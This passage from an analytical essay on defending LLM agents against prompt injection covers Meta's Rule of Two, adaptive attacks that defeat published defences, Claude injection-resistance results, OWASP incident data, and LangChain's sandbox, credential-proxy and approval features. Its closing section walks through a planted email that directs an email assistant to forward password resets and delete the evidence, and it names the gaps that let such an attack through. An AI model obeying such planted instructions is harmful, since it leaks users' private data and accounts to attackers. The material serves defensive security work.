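Beurer-Kellner and colleagues agree with Willison about general-purpose agents, which they think are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They propose building agents for narrower jobs instead.

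Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to harms other than theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example through human approval. In Meta's examples, a travel assistant can read the web and the user's private information, but must ask before it books anything. A research assistant can browse and fill in forms anywhere, but gets almost no private data. A coding agent can change internal systems, but reads only material from trusted authors.

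Willison at first thought this rule was the best practical advice available. He later objected that it treats an agent as safe if it takes untrusted input and can change things but has no private data. Such an agent can still do damage, for instance if an attacker has it vandalise a public website.

### Models that resist better

The designs above restrict an agent even when no one is attacking it. Developers could restrict agents less if models, or detectors running alongside them, reliably rejected injected instructions. Model makers are keen to show progress on this. In July, Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who was more excited about Claude Opus 5's resistance to injection than about any of its benchmark scores.

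Earlier claims of this kind did not hold up well. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to allow almost no successful attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence used special markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. A standard set of attacks succeeded against it about 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

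Detectors can also interfere with ordinary work. In the *AgentSys* tests, 6.8% of attacks succeeded against a detector from the company ProtectAI, but the agent completed only 41% of its normal tasks. When the user's request was instead repeated after the untrusted text, 14.7% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 63% of its tasks.

Newer models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before the current Fable 5.2, gives results from two tests designed by Gray Swan. One used 1,804 attacks from public competitions, selected because they worked on many models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 0.1% of single attempts and in 1.0% of cases within 15 attempts. Among other companies' models, the lowest success rate within 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

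The other test used an automated attacker that had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. It then had 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against the newer models.

| Model | Known attacks: success within 15 attempts | Trained attacker: scenarios broken, without detectors | Trained attacker: scenarios broken, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
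| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 had the best score against known attacks, but the trained attacker succeeded against it in more scenarios than against Opus 5. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is therefore a poor predictor of what a prepared attacker can do. Claude Sonnet 5 was far more resistant to the trained attacker, which succeeded in 7 scenarios without detectors and 5 with them.

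Anthropic describes this test as deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and each attempt increases the risk of detection. That argument is reasonable for a private company's internal agent but weaker for a widely used product, since an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it.

These results support Willison's claim that filters and training won't reach 100%, but his hypothetical 99% filter poorly describes how the best current models handle known attacks. Fewer attacks succeed against a more resistant model, but a successful attacker can still do just as much with the agent's tools.

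### How much harm has happened

Public records contain relatively few victims of prompt injection, though there should be many by now if agents are this exposed. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of security risks, again ranked prompt injection first in its new top ten for language model applications, released on 4 August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks only by the number of incidents.

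OWASP took its incident evidence from public vulnerability databases. It collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to use, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). ReversingLabs adds that this evidence counted for only a quarter of the ranking, so the opinions of security practitioners could keep prompt injection at the top.

OWASP attributes the gap to companies' efforts to stop injection, which keep most clear cases out of public databases. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if few attackers were trying. Databases may also classify some injection cases as other kinds of flaw. LangGrinch, for example, is a serialisation flaw, even though prompt injection is the most common way to exploit it.

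There is some evidence that people have attempted prompt injection outside the laboratory. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite earlier work that found injected instructions on public web pages, but this does not show that any agent followed them. Willison's list of vulnerable products is similarly limited because it consists largely of weaknesses that researchers reported and vendors then fixed.

The incident record better supports his concern about what agents are allowed to do. "Excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that sponsors the project, said that this was where expert judgement and the incident data agreed most clearly. Not all of these incidents involve an attacker, because an agent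 with too many permissions can also cause damage by mistake.

Despite the low count of injection incidents, OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's defences, and to limit in advance what the model can do and where its output can go.

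## What LangChain tells developers to do, and what that protects

LangChain also tells developers to plan for a model that does the wrong thing. In its security policy for applications that connect a model to files, APIs and databases, it asks them to grant only the permissions an application needs, anticipate misuse, and combine several layers of defence because no single layer is perfect.

LangChain's advice on misuse is the most useful against prompt injection. It tells developers to assume that a model may use any credential in every way its permissions allow. If a database password permits deletion, they should expect the model to delete something. They then don't need to estimate how often attacks succeed. On the mock job marketplace, a read-only connection would have prevented the deleted tables and the replaced email address, but not the theft of the users table, which only required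 reading.

The policy gives an example for each kind of access:

| Access | What a user might ask the agent to do | LangChain's remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Delete files, or read sensitive ones | Limit the agent to one directory of safe files, and consider a container |
| External API | Write malicious data, or delete data | Issue read-only keys, or allow only endpoints that resist such misuse |
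| Database | Drop a table or change its structure | Limit the credentials to the tables the agent needs, and consider making them read-only |

In all three examples a user makes the harmful request, and the policy doesn't mention prompt injection. The remedies work equally well against text planted by a stranger, because a read-only key blocks changes no matter who asked for them. But a developer who read only this policy might think that an assistant with one trusted user, like Marvin, needed little protection. The examples also don't include an agent sending data to an outsider.

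### The warning about retrieved documents

In its newer documentation, LangChain warns that no prompt or delimiter strategy "fully prevents indirect prompt injection". The warning appears in a tutorial on retrieval-augmented generation, where the prompts instruct the model to treat retrieved passages as data and the search tool puts a source header on each passage. LangChain says these measures sometimes help but are not reliable.

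The main agent in the tutorial searches a document store but receives only file paths. Subagents read the passages and report back. This resembles the dual-model pattern, but the reports are free text added directly to the main agent's context, so a planted instruction could reach the main agent through them.

LangChain advises developers to check that each answer cites the expected pages and matches the retrieved text. This check adds work to every answer. It would catch claims the model invents, but not false claims copied from a poisoned document, because those would match the retrieved text.

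### Sandboxes and hidden credentials

An agent that runs its own code could damage its host machine, so LangChain recommends a sandbox. According to LangChain's *Sandboxes*, an agent built with Deep Agents can run any command inside the sandbox, but those commands can't read the host's files or environment variables or interfere with its other programs.

The sandbox does not protect its own contents. In what LangChain calls context injection, an attacker uses part of an agent's input to steer it. The attacker can make the agent run any command in the sandbox and send out whatever it finds there, so LangChain tells developers never to put secrets inside, even short-lived ones with narrow permissions.

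That rule is hard to follow if the whole agent runs inside the sandbox. This arrangement closely resembles development on a laptop, but the agent's API keys have to be inside too, and developers must rebuild the sandbox image for every update. Developers can instead run the agent on their own server and use the sandbox as a tool, sending it commands only when there is code to run. The keys then stay outside, and a sandbox failure doesn't erase the agent's progress, but every command has a network delay.

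LangChain's preferred way to handle secrets is to put any action that needs a credential in a tool outside the sandbox. The agent calls the tool by name and never receives the credential. But a network block on the sandbox would not stop a send-email tool built this way.

Sometimes code in the sandbox has to call an outside service itself. LangChain's commercial platform, LangSmith, handles these calls with a proxy, which Loganathan (2026) describes in *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*. The code makes an ordinary request without a credential. The proxy checks the developer's rules for that destination, then blocks the request, lets it through or attaches the credential. It can also fetch short-lived tokens from the developer's own server, and it rejects the request if that server doesn't supply one.

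Loganathan argues that an agent needs "the effect of the credential" rather than the credential itself. Hiding a key keeps an attacker from stealing it, and a stolen key works from anywhere until someone revokes it. But an attacker who controls the agent can still use the hidden credential through it. According to LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy*, code in a sandbox can write directly to Amazon's cloud storage if the hidden credential allows it, even when the developer has attached the storage folder as read-only. Hidden credentials therefore need narrow permissions too.

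Developers can also use the proxy to limit where the sandbox connects, by listing either permitted or blocked destinations. A list of blocked destinations is weak protection, because an attacker can use any address that isn't on it. If the developer sets no list, the sandbox can reach any public hostname, unless LangChain restricts the customer to its own list of permitted destinations. LangChain does this by default for organisations without an Enterprise plan. Its list includes GitHub and the main package registries, which coding agents need, but an attacker might be able to send data out through a GitHub account.

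Verma (2026) writes in *How to Choose the Right Sandbox for Your Agent* that there is "no surefire way to prevent prompt injection" and that the lethal trifecta probably applies to the reader's agent. Although the article promotes LangChain's sandboxes, Verma concedes that sandboxes alone don't fully remove any part of the trifecta. Verma also warns that damage from one attack can persist in a reused sandbox. Deep Agents normally gives each conversation its own sandbox, but developers can choose to share one across all of an assistant's conversations.

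### Human approval and middleware

Middleware is code that a developer inserts into the agent loop, for example before the model is called or before a tool runs. LangChain provides human approval in this form. As LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* explains, the standard sequence is:

1. The model writes one or more tool calls.
2. The middleware compares them with the developer's list of tools that need approval.
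3. If any call needs approval, LangGraph saves the agent's state and the agent pauses.
4. A person approves the call, edits it, rejects it, or supplies an answer in the tool's place.
5. The framework runs the approved and edited calls and tells the model about any rejection.

Developers can add a condition so that only some calls to a tool pause for approval, such as those that write outside a particular folder. This saves the reviewer time, but the framework checks the condition again when the agent resumes. If the condition no longer requires approval, the tool runs even if the reviewer rejected the call. This could happen if the condition depends on a list of contacts that changes during the pause.

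Most of these protections are off until a developer turns them on:

| Feature | Default | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Off | List the tools and provide storage for the paused state |
| Shell commands in Deep Agents | Unavailable | Choose a sandbox or the local shell option |
| Personal-data filter | Off; once added, it checks only the user's messages | Extend it to model output and tool results |
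| Credential proxy | No credentials added | Write a rule for each service |
| Network limits on LangSmith sandboxes | On for most customers without an Enterprise plan | Otherwise, list the permitted destinations |

LangChain's *LocalShellBackend* gives an agent unrestricted command-line access to the developer's machine. LangChain warns against using it in production or with untrusted user input, but lists coding assistants on a developer's own machine as an appropriate use. Those assistants often read web pages and code written by strangers, which can contain malicious instructions even when the developer trusts the user.

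LangChain's *Guardrails* mentions blocking prompt injection as a use for middleware, but it describes no ready-made detector. Its two sample filters show how to write middleware, but they would miss most indirect attacks. One checks only the first message of the conversation for banned words. The other uses a second model to check whether the agent's final reply is safe, but by then the agent may already have sent an email.

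LangChain calls human approval one of the most effective guardrails for high-stakes decisions, but it warns in its sandbox documentation that a sufficiently creative attack can get past a human reviewer. The warning is for developers who put secrets in a sandbox against LangChain's advice. LangChain tells them to require approval for every tool call, restrict network access and monitor outgoing traffic, but it still considers the setup unsafe. Reviewers may also want to approve an action once and let it repeat without further approval, which NVIDIA considers inadequate.

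### Who is responsible for an injection

LangChain's *Deep Agents* repository says that the software follows a "trust the LLM" model, in which the agent can do anything its tools allow. The phrase is misleading, because the repository advises developers to set limits in the tools and the sandbox rather than rely on the model to limit its own actions.

In March 2026 John Kennedy, a member of LangChain's organisation on GitHub, proposed a draft threat model for the deepagents project, titled *docs: add threat model for deepagents monorepo*. A threat model sets out what could go wrong in a system and which protections apply. His draft covered six threats but put prompt injection that leads to arbitrary tool use out of scope. Kennedy argued that the project controls neither the model nor the hostile content a user exposes it to, so its responsibility ends at providing a way for humans to approve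 actions.

A reviewer asked why injection was out of scope when it could affect many other components. Kennedy replied that LangChain doesn't restrict which models developers use, so it can't guarantee how safely those models behave. That is a good reason not to promise that a model will resist an attack, but a weaker reason to leave the attack out of a threat model, because LangChain still decides what the framework permits after an attack succeeds.

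The draft also called human approval the "default security control", but the approval code it cited belongs to the Deep Agents terminal program. In the library, approval applies only if the developer configures it, according to LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* page for Deep Agents. Even the terminal program can run unattended. LangChain's *deepagents-cli* explains that if the user supplies a list of permitted shell commands, the program checks shell commands against the list and approves every other tool call automatically.

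Reviewers also objected to other protections in the draft, including virtual_mode, a setting that confines an agent's file paths to a chosen directory. One reviewer said it "wasn't really done for security purposes". Developers who follow the security policy's advice to limit an agent to one directory could easily rely on the wrong setting. In the workshop *Bonus: Security Considerations for Deep Agents*, participants saw that setting root_dir, the agent's starting directory, did not block access to a system file elsewhere on the machine.

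LangChain's rules for security researchers divide responsibility in much the same way. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, updated in February 2026, usually excludes reports of prompt injection "without demonstrated exploitability". It always excludes problems that affect only LangChain's users and involve no flaw under LangChain's control. The langchain_experimental package is also out of scope.

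A flaw like LangGrinch would qualify under these rules because the fault was in LangChain's code. A working attack on Marvin probably would not, because the framework would have run each tool as designed. The developer who gave Marvin those tools would be responsible. This is reasonable for a company that never sees most of the applications built with its library, but it relies on developers knowing about the risk, which LangChain's main security policy doesn't mention.

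### Applying the advice to an email assistant

LangChain's *Build a personal assistant with subagents* teaches developers to build an email assistant. A supervising agent passes requests to an email agent, whose send_email tool accepts any recipients. The first version sends email without approval, which LangChain says developers can add "as desired". The tutorial's tool only simulates sending, and the assistant can't read a mailbox. If a developer connected it to a real account and added a tool for reading mail, it would be very similar to Marvin.

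Suppose the developer then follows LangChain's advice, and a stranger's email tells the assistant to forward password resets and delete the evidence. Each measure stops a different part of the attack:

| Measure | What it stops | What the attacker can still do | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mailbox access, with a separate tool for sending | Deleting the evidence | Read private mail and forward it | The assistant can't delete or file messages |
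| Sandbox | Damage to the host from code the agent runs | Use the email tools, which run outside the sandbox | Setup, running costs and a delay on each command |
| Hidden token | Stealing the token to use elsewhere | Send mail through the assistant | Extra tools or proxy rules to maintain |
| Network block on the sandbox | Sending data out by web request from the sandbox | Send data by email | Someone must list every site the agent's code needs |
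| Restricted recipients | Forwarding mail to an unknown address | Mislead or leak data to permitted recipients | The assistant can't write to new contacts |
| Approval before sending | Any harmful email the reviewer recognises | Disguise the request as an ordinary one | The owner's time, and no unattended sending |

The theft still succeeds with only the first four measures in place. The assistant is allowed to read the messages and send mail, so it can forward the password resets without seeing the token. The owner would have a better chance of noticing, because the stranger's email would still be in the inbox, but by then the attacker may have taken over the account.

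A proxy can't fill this gap either, because its rules check a request's destination, path and headers but not its contents. A rule that lets the assistant send mail would therefore allow a message to the attacker as well as one to a colleague.

Restricting recipients would stop this attack, provided the check is in the tool's code and covers every address. The tutorial's send_email also has a cc field, so checking only the main recipient field would let the attacker receive a copy. The assistant also mustn't be able to edit the list of permitted addresses, or a planted instruction could make it add the attacker's address before sending the email.

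If approval were required only for addresses outside the list, the owner could write to new people without reviewing every message. The approval should apply to send_email itself, where the owner can see the recipients and the full text. The supervising agent's email tool takes only a plain-language description of the task, so approving that call would not show the owner what the assistant was about to send.

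Neither measure gives much protection when the attacker is someone the owner has asked the assistant to answer, as in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example. The attacker is then a legitimate recipient, and an owner who reviews the reply may be unable to see the private data hidden in it.
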